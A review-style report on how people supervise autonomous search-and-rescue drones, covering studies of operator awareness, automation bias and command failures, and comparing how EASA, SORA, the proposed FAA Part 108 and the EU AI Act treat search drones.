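Supervisors may lose awareness of what their drones are doing before they run out of time to attend to them. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that displayed a miniature three-dimensional model of the site. They conclude that pilots can manage five to ten drones while maintaining awareness. With more drones, the mental effort grew, and the pilots increasingly waited for alerts and reacted to them. A building inspection follows a planned route, so a search would probably be harder to supervise.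 Zhou and colleagues also point out that the effort of monitoring several robots often cancels the gain from having them.

Better displays can help somewhat. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people watched for rare hazards around autonomous ground vehicles and drones. Tactile signals, with or without a visual display, improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without adding to their workload. These ratings may overstate awareness, because someone who has missed a hazard may still feel well informed.

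### Writing down who decides

DroneResponse is a research system from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, in which several drones help emergency crews with tasks such as finding a person in a river. In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer describe how the system's developers specify which decisions people make and which the drones make. The developers list each drone's possible roles, such as searching or tracking, the decisions it makes in each role, and the permissions it needs to make them. A person can intervene by supplying information, changing a permission or issuing a command.

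Seventeen questions help a team fill in these lists. They include what triggers a human command, how the drone should respond to it, and when a person might overrule the software. In one worked example, a drone is tracking someone in the water when its battery runs low. By default, the other drones select a replacement before it flies home. Answering the questions shows the team that this selection requires the position of every drone and permission to make the swap, and that the rescuers want the right to choose a different drone. The resulting diagram shows the operator assigning the task to a second drone and the software cancelling the automatic selection. Without that cancellation, the software might replace the operator's choice.

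Permissions can also change during a mission. An operator might stop letting a drone track people without approval when the weather differs from that in the detector's training images. In an example from discussions with the US Navy, a drone that finds someone overboard with no other help nearby lands on the water as a beacon when its battery runs down, instead of flying home. The safest fallback for the drone may be the wrong one for the casualty, though an operator can restore the normal return.

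The method had seen little use when Agrawal and colleagues described it. They had tried its questions on a firefighting case, answering them afterwards from earlier discussions, but had not yet built the resulting interactions into DroneResponse. They also cite research in which frequent changes of autonomy level reduced operators' awareness, so a design with many adjustable permissions could reduce it too. For a search team, permission to mark ground as searched would be important, but none of their five river-rescue scenarios covers it.

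### Explanations that people believed

A supervisor can overrule a bad decision only after recognising it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested whether on-screen explanations help in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). They made five recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long, in which drones changed their behaviour and the screen gave a reason, such as mist or a detected person. Some reasons were false. Seventy-eight online workers watched one recording each, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

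When two drones reacted at about the same time, 64% of the workers who saw short explanations understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang sensibly recommend short explanations for simultaneous events, but this comparison is only weak evidence for that advice. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 16 people, so the difference is two or three people and could easily be due to chance.

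The results on false reports are more worrying. In one recording, a drone misidentified an object as a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The evidence was available in the video. About four in five workers looked at the video or wanted to when they had one event to follow, but only about a fifth reported viewing both drones' videos when they had two.

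Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that an explanation does not protect against a false report. They also conclude that explanations made the bias worse, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison.

The same experts did much better with a mechanical failure, which the display marked with a blinking icon and a message that the drone needed manual control. Six of the seven noticed and said they would take over. People responded well to a clear alarm but often missed an error that the screen presented as normal. A person the drone fails to detect is even harder to notice, because nothing appears on the screen.

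To reduce overload, the interface gives a detailed explanation, with video frames, only when the software's confidence is low. This could make confident errors harder to catch, because they come with the least evidence. When the software detects a person, it would be safer to show the picture every time and save space by shortening the messages about weather.

Trusting the software too little also hinders the search. If a drone raises 50 false alerts for every true one, an operator who dismisses every alert is right about 98% of the time but misses every person the drone detects. An operator who distrusts the software may also insist on flying by hand, which leaves less attention for the search.

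Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe trust as building up while people watch a machine behave correctly in varied settings. During a search, the supervisor sees the drone's finds and false alarms but seldom learns of a person it missed. Experience can therefore teach supervisors how far to trust an alert, but they need the results of trials with hidden volunteers to judge how far to trust a report that an area is empty.

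### Commands that the drone ignored

A supervisor who notices a problem in time still needs the drone to respond correctly to commands. DroneResponse runs on top of PX4, a widely used autopilot, and each has its own states and rules for moving between them. The pilot's handheld controller can also trigger state changes. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 crash in Britain that began when unreliable satellite and compass signals caused a drone to switch automatically to a mode that no longer held its position. The operator did not realise this at first.

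The researchers looked for similar faults in DroneResponse by fuzz testing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and checks what happens. Each simulated flight reached a chosen state, such as take-off or hovering. The program then sent a command after a random delay, sometimes with wind, poor satellite signals or a boundary the drone was not supposed to cross. A decision tree classified each result. For example, it counted a flight as a failure if the drone completed its mission after the pilot had taken manual control.

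The 11,160 tests took 248 hours, and 77 failed. Chambers and colleagues traced these failures to 11 causes. Three were mistakes in the decision tree, one was a fault in the autopilot, and seven were real faults in how the system changed modes. They then tested six of those seven faults on a physical drone.

| Failure in simulation | Result on the physical drone |
|---|---|
| Ignored a command to land while hovering | Same: began to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
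| Ignored a switch to manual control during take-off | Same: took off without handing over control |
| Switched rapidly between automatic flight and landing | Same: nearly crashed before the pilot recovered it |
| Ignored a command to return during take-off | Same |
| Delayed manual control after crossing a boundary | Not reproduced |
| Ignored manual control after a boundary warning | Not reproduced: obeyed at once |

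Whether the command failed during take-off depended on when it was given. It failed in all 20 runs when given within the first second and in 65% of runs when given between one and five seconds. After five seconds it always worked, so a pilot who tried the switch only once, ten seconds into a flight, would not have found the fault.

The ignored return command had a different cause, which was that the requirements did not specify what "return" should mean for a drone that is still taking off. The team decided that the drone should land.

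DroneResponse's developers had found only one of the seven faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The method may have missed others, and Chambers and colleagues tested only one system, but the result is strong evidence that ordinary testing can miss faults in human control. A safety case that relies on a supervisor's ability to intervene should include tests of every command in every state, with varied delays.

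### People as time ranges and yes-or-no answers

In *Verification of a Search-and-Rescue Drone With Humans in the Loop*, Hendry, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) built a formal model of a search drone that includes the people who operate it. They based it on how mountain-rescue teams use a drone in the Brecon Beacons in Wales. A pilot steers the drone or watches it fly automatically, and an observer studies the video and tells the pilot when to stop.

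The model started from an existing list of the team's tasks, with minimum and maximum times. Hendry and colleagues drew these as a sequence diagram, in which each person or device has a vertical line and arrows between the lines represent messages. They reduced human behaviour to a few simple elements:

- An action takes any time within a range. Turning on the handheld controller, for instance, takes between 90 and 150 time units.
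- A judgement is a yes or a no, such as whether the controls respond, and either answer is possible.
- A repeated action has a limit. The pilot's area search can go round its loop at most ten times.

They combined this with a model of the drone's software and expressed both in CSP, a mathematical language for processes that exchange messages. A program called FDR then checked every path through the combined model.

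Hendry and colleagues report one property, that the search begins within ten minutes of somebody turning the drone on. The property held, but it failed when they shortened the limit to five minutes. The program returned a counterexample in which time ran out while the pilot was 74 seconds into testing the controls. The counterexample is useful to a rescue team because it identifies a step to shorten or do earlier.

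The proof depends on the assumed time ranges. In an invented example, three consecutive steps take at most 150, 120 and 200 seconds, so the search starts within 470 seconds and meets a limit of 600. If a pilot with cold hands needs an extra minute for each step, the total can reach 650 seconds, a case the proof does not cover.

The model also assumes that people follow the prescribed steps and finish within the stated times. It does not represent whether a judgement is correct, so it treats a pilot who mistakenly decides that the controls respond the same as one who is right. It also leaves out boredom, one of the human behaviours that came up in Hendry and colleagues' earlier interviews with 14 professionals about designing robots that people control. The property does not cover what happens once the search has begun, when the observer may miss someone in the video.

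Developers could extend the model with a path on which the observer misses the person, and check whether the procedure still leads to a second look at the same ground. They would need experiments rather than a proof to find out how often observers miss people.

### When the radio link fails

A supervisor who loses the radio link can no longer control the drone, so its fallback has to work without help. Many drones then land where they are or fly back to the launch point. Ryan, Badyal and colleagues explain in *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* why neither is automatically safe. Their drone inspects newly blasted tunnels that people may not enter. If it landed there, the rough floor might damage it, its battery could ignite methane or coal dust, and nobody could safely fetch it. It would also have no satellite signal to guide it back to the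 launch point.

Their first solution was to record the pilot's commands during the flight and reverse them when the link fails, so that the drone retraces a route that was clear on the way in. But rocks can fall in the meantime, and dust in the rotors can push the drone off course. The drone also cannot simply match its view on the way back with what it recorded on the way in, because its camera faces forward.

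Ryan and colleagues therefore added requirements. Staff must not put new objects in the tunnels during a flight, and the drone must detect obstacles and steer round them. If it cannot find a route, it should try to reach the nearest reflective marker on the tunnel roof, hover there in case the link returns, and land when its time runs out.

Battery life also limits when the drone can retrace its route after losing its link, though the paper does not calculate this limit. Flights last at most about 15 minutes, so if the way back takes as long as the way out, the drone can retrace its route only if the link fails in the first seven and a half minutes. If the link fails later, the drone needs a shorter way home unless the pilot has already turned back.

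Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this function is still thin. Simulation exposed a logic error that stopped an early version from reversing the commands. But the simulated drone could pass through tunnel walls, repeated runs gave different results, and the simulation did not demonstrate that the drone met the requirements for avoiding obstacles or for hovering and landing. They conclude that simulation helped with early design but may provide only limited assurance for a finished design.

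On an open hillside a search drone can usually navigate by satellite, so it has more choices if it loses its link. It could go back along its track to the last place where the link worked, since a ridge may be blocking the signal. If that fails, it could fly home at a height agreed in advance with any helicopter crew. The delay before it reacts also matters. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the application responds after 20 seconds without a signal and the autopilot after 60. A drone flying straight on at 15 metres per second would cover 300 metres in the first case and 900 in the second.

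Developers also need to decide what happens when the link comes back. In one fault that Chambers and colleagues found, the drone resumed automatic flight with an out-of-date target and flew jerkily. If the detector runs on the ground, the software should not mark areas photographed while the link was down as searched on the map until the pictures have arrived and a person or program has examined them.

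### Forty minutes to find six cones

The argument for giving drones more autonomy is that people could give the attention they save to other work. Hunter Ray, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder and a volunteer rescuer, told the magazine Aerospace America that most people can learn to fly a drone in three to ten hours. Coordinating a search takes much longer to learn. Ray had noticed that some operations needed up to three people for one drone, and developed SAFARI (Search Autonomy For Aerial Robotic Intelligence), software to let one person direct a drone.

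In the trial, 34 people, half of whom had never operated a drone, each had 40 minutes to find six traffic cones on the university campus. The cones stood for radioactive debris from an air collision. Participants had to keep clear of imaginary medical helicopters, listen to the radio for clues and deal with tasks designed to distract them. They could use three levels of automation: steering with a joystick, setting a few waypoints and letting the software plan the route between them, or marking places for the drone to visit or avoid. The software used those marks to map priorities for the whole area and plan the flight.

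Participants who used the priority map found more cones, had significantly better situational awareness and found the drone less complicated to operate. One participant, Darren Keralla, who has flown drones on about 75 real missions, said the automation left more attention for "the bigger picture".

These results come from the magazine's report, which gives no counts, averages or margins of error. The researchers planned at the time to submit a paper, but none has appeared. It is unclear from the report whether participants chose their level of automation. If they did, the more capable ones may have been more willing to try the map, and would have found more cones anyway. Ray also has a commercial interest, because he founded a company to sell similar software. Bright cones on a campus are much easier to find than a person lying under trees, so the trial cannot show that people using the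 map would miss fewer casualties.

In a published paper from the same group, *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) examined whether the software correctly infers what a searcher wants. They gave ten public-safety experts an invented search for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometres of mountains, without flying any aircraft. The experts drew areas on a tablet, added instructions such as "go inside", and saw the resulting map of priorities within seconds.

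The experts rated the system's usability at 73 out of 100, where 68 or more is above average, and one commented that it "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". Their lowest rating was for how confident they felt using it. Ray and colleagues also showed each expert 12 pairs of routes, and the expert's preference matched the software's only 57% of the time on average. One expert revised the instructions 17 times and still considered starting again.

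This matters most when people set only the goals. A pilot with a joystick notices at once if the drone goes the wrong way, but a commander who has sketched some priorities may not discover for half an hour that the software gave too much weight to footpaths. Displaying the map of priorities before take-off is a good safeguard because the commander can then see a wrong interpretation while it is still easy to correct. A short list of places the planned flight will not reach would also help.

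### When a supervisor counts as a safeguard

More autonomy probably frees an expert's attention for the radio, the map and the ground teams, but this makes the expert less likely to notice when the drone has made a mistake. A developer who describes the supervisor in the safety case as concentrating on the wider search should not also rely on that person to catch every false detection within eight seconds.

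The experiments suggest it is reasonable to have people set priorities, judge a sighting when they have the picture and some time, and respond to clear requests for help. People are unreliable at spotting an error that the system reports with confidence while several other things are happening, and they are too slow to prevent a nearby collision. Naming a supervisor in a document does not protect against these failures, even if it satisfies a regulator's requirement for human oversight.

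Developers can measure how much a supervisor helps by planting faults, as Proma and colleagues did with their mine drone, but with a person in charge. The supervisor would handle radio traffic and distractions like those in the SAFARI trial while testers introduced a false detection, a frozen map or a drone that has stopped reporting detections. The testers would record whether the supervisor noticed the fault, how long that took and whether their command worked. To claim with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least nine in ten faults of one kind, the testers would need 29 successes in 29 trials, preferably with 29 different people. For any fault that supervisors often miss, the safety case should assume that nobody will intervene.

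## What European and United States aviation rules ask of a search drone

Aviation regulators want people to oversee automated drones, and EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA also has the most detailed plan for judging trained software, but nearly all of it is still a proposal. The aviation rules already in force address the risk that the aircraft will fall on someone or hit a helicopter. They do not cover how many missing people the drone overlooks, and many state rescue services fall outside them.

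### Proposed and in force in Europe

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft issued for comment. It contains specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. The specifications are general, and EASA has not yet tied them to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft.

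A second proposal is supposed to do that. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The consultation list contained no such proposal in late July, and EASA's account of its AI work to a September conference does not mention one either. A drone maker has no duty to follow the specifications until EASA adopts both parts.

EASA develops the underlying ideas in a concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers software that assists people or works alongside them. EASA describes it as a set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for an approval, but it is not law. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still labelled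 the paper as proposed.

Industry standards are unfinished too. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write that aviation has no certification process for AI-based systems, and that DO-178C and its companion standards are insufficient for them. They expected ED-324, the first standard written for such systems, to appear during 2026.

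### Learning assurance, step by step

DO-178C relies on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. This tracing fails for a trained network, such as a detector that marks people in daylight photographs, so learning assurance replaces it. EASA arranges the work in a W shape, with one V for the data and training and a second for the software that runs on the aircraft.

The developers first define the conditions in which the detector is meant to work. The operational domain covers the whole system, with conditions such as daylight, light wind and a height of 40 to 60 metres. The operational design domain covers the trained component, and Werner and colleagues stress that it must be more detailed than the operational domain. For the detector, it would have to include whatever changes the picture: the width of ground per pixel, blur, contrast, and how much of the person is visible.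 On Mount Učka, recall at the same resolution differed between flights on a single day, so a design domain that listed only resolution would have been incomplete.

EASA calls these domains a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposed Issue 03. The post explains that the developer can no longer trace an output to a rule, so the developer shows instead that the output arose within the declared conditions. This is weaker evidence. A commander can learn from it that the detector can usually handle that kind of photograph, but not whether the detector was right about this one.

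Werner and colleagues tested their method for writing such domains on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. But collision avoidance is a favourable case for the method because its inputs are already physical quantities, unlike the pixels of a hillside photograph.

The data have to represent the design domain and cover all of it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes (hypercubes) and checking how much data falls in each. The paper calls the demand for complete coverage a significant engineering hurdle, and the arithmetic supports this. Six picture characteristics with five bands each give 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. At 100 pictures per box, the developers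 would need about 1.6 million pictures, and a seventh characteristic would raise this to 7.8 million. They could leave out boxes that no search will enter, but they would have to justify each exclusion.

The training and test data must also be independent of each other. If pictures of the same volunteer on the same afternoon are in both sets, the detector may score well by recognising that volunteer's jacket. The July figures for the Učka detector would not meet this requirement because they came from the dataset used to train it.

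During training, the developers record the network's design, the training settings and the reasons for choosing them. EASA also expects a figure for generalisation, meaning how much worse the detector may do on new data than on the data already seen. For a finished detector and a separate test set, one simple bound is

true miss rate ≤ observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 cases, 5% of them missed and δ at 0.05, the true miss rate is at most about 9%. With 100 cases the bound is 17%.

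The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn from the same population as real search cases. If the Učka team had properly tested the detector on 1,000 people in July and it had missed 4%, the bound would have been 8%. In October, at the same resolution, the detector missed between 29% and 49%. The team could not have predicted this from July data, however much they collected, so for a search drone the choice of test sites and weather matters more than the formula.

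The fourth step is to verify the trained model against its requirements, using data that was not used in training and paying attention to rare and borderline conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. Mathematical proof could cover the untested inputs for a collision-avoidance network, but for photographs of people the available proofs cover little more than small changes to individual pixels. The blog post on Issue 03 describes EASA's answer as "bounded and managed uncertainty", which means limiting the conditions of use and then adding safeguards for what remains unknown.

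Finally, the developers verify the model again on the hardware that will fly, because recall measured on a workstation may not hold on the drone. Engineers usually train the network on powerful computers, then convert it for a small processor on the drone, often by rounding its weights. If the detector reports anything with a confidence of at least 0.5, a person who scored 0.502 on the workstation might score 0.497 on the drone and disappear from the results. The drone may also process images more slowly. If a person is in view for two and a half seconds, the detector processes 75 frames at 30 frames a second, but only seven at three frames a second.

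EASA's proposed requirements continue after approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that organisations will have to define performance indicators and detect deviations in service. It also rules out learning during operations, so only a tested version flies, and each update goes through a controlled change process. Monitoring in service should work well for flight functions, but for a detector it will mostly count false alarms, so an operator would also have to repeat trials with hidden volunteers to track misses.

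For a search planner trained by reinforcement learning, assurance has to cover the simulated scenarios, as it did for the delivery vehicle. The design domain should also include errors in the probability map, which flight engineers could easily omit from their list. A strong bias in the map more than halved the share of victims that Dantas and colleagues' planner found.

### Three search drones on EASA's levels

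EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. At Level 1, the software helps a person perceive or decide. At Level 2, it acts by itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 0, for background analysis without a direct user, hardly applies to searches.

| Search drone | Likely level | What the person does | Error the person is least likely to correct |
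|---|---|---|---|
| Flags photographs for review | 1 | Judges each flag and decides where to search | A photograph that the software did not flag |
| Replans its route under supervision | 2 | Watches, and can override any decision | A plausible route that avoids the right ground |
| Takes off from a dock and searches unattended | 3 | Responds to an alert, or is absent | Ground wrongly marked as searched |

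The proposed Issue 03 splits Level 3 into 3A, where a remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where nobody is involved. The blog post describes an independent "operational oversight system" that replaces the absent person by imitating a watchful supervisor. That could work for a low battery or a drifting position, but like any other monitor, it could not reliably catch a person the detector missed. 3A has the same weakness, because the system raises no alert when it misses someone.

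The levels measure authority, and authority is a poor guide to consequences in a search. The software at Monviso would be at Level 1, the least demanding of the three. Yet if nobody opens the photographs that such a program leaves unflagged, it has in effect settled what people will look at. (That program might escape EASA altogether, because it ran on the ground after the drones had landed and controlled no part of the flight.)

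EASA's second scale, the assurance level, depends on how much damage a failure could do. Aviation judges that damage by the effect on the aircraft and its surroundings, so a missed casualty ranks near the bottom of the scale, as it does under DO-178C. The same summary from September 2026 contains a more promising rule for software tools used by approved organisations. A tool needs no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but if they rely on an output without checking it, the evidence has to match the risk. Under this rule, a search program would need little evidence for its flags, because rescuers check every one, but a great deal for a claim that an area is empty, which nobody checks.

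Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until about 2050. The search drones over Mount Učka were already steering themselves in 2024, so those dates are not a guide to when search drones can do this. Operating permission for a small drone depends on the risk of the flight and much less on the software.

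### What SORA counts

In Europe, a drone flight too risky for the "open" category, for example because the drone flies out of its pilot's sight, normally belongs to the "specific" category. The operator then needs an authorisation, usually based on the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). EASA proposed the newest version of SORA, 2.5, in *Regular update of the AMC & GM* to simplify the process while keeping safety high. It adopted new guidance in *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

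SORA first assigns a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below it. It then assigns an air risk class based on the kind of airspace, from a (almost no other aircraft) to d (busy). The operator can lower either class with measures such as a parachute or a restricted flying time. The two classes together determine the SAIL, a level from I to VI that sets how strict the requirements are for the drone, the crew and the procedures.

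For a drone less than a metre across that flies at no more than 25 metres per second, without any such measures, the results look like this:

| Flight | Ground risk class | Air risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside with fewer than 5 people per km² | 2 | b | II |
| The same hillside, if other aircraft raise the air risk to c | 2 | c | IV |
| Suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per km² | 5 | c | IV |

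Ground risk is based on the expected number of deaths per flying hour, which is roughly the crash rate times the number of people per square metre times the area in which a crash would be fatal. If that area is 10 square metres and the target is one death per million hours, a drone may crash once in 50 hours over land with 5 people per square kilometre, but only once in 50,000 hours where there are 5,000 people per square kilometre. This is a sensible way to match evidence to risk, and it means a mountain rescue team does not have to prove that its drone is as reliable as one that flies over a city.

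Higher levels require much more evidence. SORA 2.5 associates SAIL II with about one loss of control in 100 flying hours and SAIL IV with one in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating those rates through flying alone takes around 300 and 30,000 hours, respectively, without a loss of control. At SAIL V and VI, EASA's guidance calls for a type certificate, the approval that larger aircraft need.

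Replacing the drone's detector, which finds 95% of people, with one that finds 20% would change nothing in the table. SORA protects people who have no part in the flight, on the ground or in other aircraft, but the search plan can harm the missing walker without the drone ever touching her. The omission is reasonable because an aviation authority has no special knowledge of searching or crop surveys, and it would be odd for it to grade the results of either.

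The harm that SORA leaves out may be much larger than the harm it counts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the walker is in the area, and an hour's flight detects half the people there. The chance that she is there and the flight misses her is 30%. If one such miss in 100 led a commander to close the area and the walker died as a result, that would be 3 deaths per 1,000 flying hours, or 3,000 times the target for people on the ground. The comparison is rough, since she might have died without any drone. Even so, a SORA approval should play no part in a decision to close an area.

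### Part 108 in the United States

American operators currently need a waiver or exemption for most drone flights beyond their sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace this with standing rules for such flights at low altitude. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response among the services Part 108 could transform. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave the agency 16 months from then, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the final text had been under White House review since 10 July. The details below come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

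Under the FAA's proposal, a manufacturer would not need a type certificate. It would test the drone against a means of compliance, typically an industry standard that the FAA has accepted, and declare that the design meets it. This is faster than certification and lets standards change with the technology, but much depends on what the accepted standards contain. The proposal has no counterpart to EASA's learning assurance. A standard on detecting aircraft could include requirements for a trained network, but the FAA would have no evident reason to ask for a standard on detecting casualties.

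The proposal would also remove the pilot in the usual sense. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor the flights and intervene when necessary, without steering by hand. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. This suits search work, where the scarce skill is coordinating the search. It also makes the automation responsible for almost everything urgent, because a coordinator, even one with a certificate, would react too slowly to prevent an imminent collision.

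Right of way has caused the most argument. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026) reports that more than half of the first round of comments dealt with it. According to Ray's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), aircraft with people aboard would have to give way to a Part 108 drone except when they broadcast their position electronically, fly in the controlled airspace around busier airports, take off or land at an airport or heliport, or fly over the most densely populated areas.

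A rescue helicopter landing on a hillside, away from any heliport, would keep its priority only by broadcasting, and a ridge can block the signal from reaching the drone. If a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and a drone at 15 approach each other, and the signal first gets through at 1.5 kilometres, they would meet in 20 seconds. A coordinator who took eight seconds to react would have 12 left to avoid a collision. A search team flying under Part 108 would do better to agree separate heights and areas with the helicopter crew beforehand and treat the broadcast as a backup.

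The National Business Aviation Association argues that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could avoid them all and the FAA would not need to change the right-of-way rules (AviationPros' *NBAA Urges FAA to Consider Safety First Approach to Drone Regulations*). This arrangement is better for rescue work if the devices are cheap enough for small aircraft to carry. According to AVweb, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

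Operators would need cybersecurity policies and procedures to keep unauthorised people out of their networks and control systems, limit what each employee can access, and respond to incidents. These duties address forged messages like those in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, but they would help less with spoofing. A team could comply fully without a procedure for unmarking ground that a spoofed drone had logged as searched.

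Rescue teams can apply for a waiver instead of waiting for Part 108. In April 2026 the FAA announced how it would use a newer power to waive any of its regulations for drones. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) reports that the FAA lists search and rescue among the infrequent, valuable uses that can qualify. Applicants must still make a safety case, but they do not have to show that the flight benefits the public as a whole.

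### How far state rescue services are exempt

Article 2(3)(a) of the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, excludes aircraft on search and rescue, police, firefighting and similar work if a public authority, or somebody acting on its behalf, carries out the work in the public interest and under the control and responsibility of a member state. It also excludes the people and organisations involved. The drone rules and SORA are based on this regulation, so they do not apply to a police drone looking for a missing child.

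Member states must still ensure that excluded flights pay due regard to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, stay safely separated from other aircraft. Under Article 2(6), they may also apply the European drone rules to their own services. A police force may therefore have to follow SORA, a national version of it, or an internal manual, depending on the country. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers training flights and demonstrations, because it applies to aircraft "while carrying out" the listed activities.

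American law reaches a similar result through the category of public aircraft, defined in 49 U.S.C. 40102 and 40125, which list search and rescue among the qualifying governmental functions. An aircraft can be a public aircraft if a state, county or city owns and operates it, or leases it exclusively for at least 90 days in a row. The agency operating the aircraft then decides for itself whether the aircraft is airworthy and its crew competent. It must still follow the traffic rules that apply to all aircraft, and drone units usually obtain an FAA authorisation for the airspace. An agency can also choose to fly under the civil rules.

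The difference matters most to volunteers. In Europe, the exclusion depends on the task and who controls it, so it may well cover a mountain rescue group that searches on behalf of a public authority, even if the group uses its own drone. In the United States, whether a drone counts as a public aircraft depends partly on ownership or a long lease. A volunteer who brings a private drone to help a sheriff therefore generally flies under civil rules, even though a deputy on the same search may be flying the same model as a public aircraft.

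Both exemptions reflect the state's responsibility for its own emergency services, not a finding that state rescuers need less evidence. In practice, no aviation regulator will ask for a safety case from the services most likely to close an area on a drone's report. Services that want one have to require it in their purchasing contracts.

### Could the AI Act cover a search tool?

The EU's AI Act can apply where aviation law does not. It exempts military, defence and national security uses, but has no general exemption for search and rescue. A system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways.

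The first concerns safety components of regulated products, which for drones means aviation rules apply. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to EASA's rules, which is why EASA issued NPA 2025-07. A collision-avoidance network could become high-risk this way, but a person detector probably could not, since the aircraft flies safely without it.

The second route is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. One entry covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, triages patients, or dispatches emergency first responders or sets priorities for dispatching them, including police, firefighters and medical aid. The wording suggests a control room and does not mention searches.

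A program that ranks valleys in the order teams should search them seems to fall within it on a plain reading, because it sets priorities for dispatch. So does a system that automatically sends help to each detected victim. Software that only marks photographs is harder to classify. Its maker could invoke Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system that performs, for instance, a merely preparatory task and poses no significant risk to health or safety. A critic could reply that the program materially influences the decision because people look only where it flags. That objection is strong if the team leaves unflagged photographs unopened, but not if people review them all, so the same software might be high-risk under one team's procedure and exempt under another's. Classification under the Act depends on the use the maker intends, so a careful maker would state in the manual whether teams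 may close an area when the software flags nothing.

If the entry applies, it would fill part of the gap that SORA leaves. Makers of high-risk systems must declare accuracy levels and the measures behind them in the instructions, keep logs, and design for human oversight, with attention to automation bias. "Accuracy" would still need to be defined by the number of people missed rather than the share of photographs classified correctly.

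None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament (2026) voted on 16 June on the Digital Omnibus, which amends both the AI Act and the basic aviation law. The National Law Review reported that it was in force from 27 July. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, the duties are postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A search tool sold today can therefore operate for at least one more winter without a decision on whether it is high-risk.

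### The dispute over proportion

Drone companies believe the authorities ask for too much. AME's *A Renewed European Roadmap for Scalable Drone Deployment* (2026), a position paper from an industry alliance, argues that the challenge is now to allow real operations rather than to validate the technology. An EASA survey in 11 countries supports the complaint. Of the 2,486 active drone authorisations it found, 496 allowed flights beyond the operator's sight, and only 89 of those were for operations reported as economically viable (Unmanned Airspace (2026)). Operators also objected to a separate set of amendments in 2026, partly because they thought the amendments would leave too little room for the safety measures that SORA allows, Unmanned Airspace reports.

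People can die when a search is delayed. At Monviso, software did in an afternoon what would have taken a small team weeks. A rule that kept such a program out of use for years while its makers assembled complete documentation would also do harm.

By contrast, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system, that people should remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, the last point would exclude nearly every image detector from such work, including those whose finds a person can check in five minutes. Keeping people as the only decision-makers also protects less than it appears to, because automation bias can lead them to accept a false report.

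In 100 hypothetical searches, the missing person is alive and in the area searched. Ground teams alone would find 60 of these people in time. A drone alone would find 50, and its misses are unrelated to those of the ground teams.

| How rescuers use the drone | People found in time |
|---|---|
| No drone | 60 |
| Drone and ground teams both search the area | 80 |
| Ground teams leave the area if the drone finds nobody | 50 |

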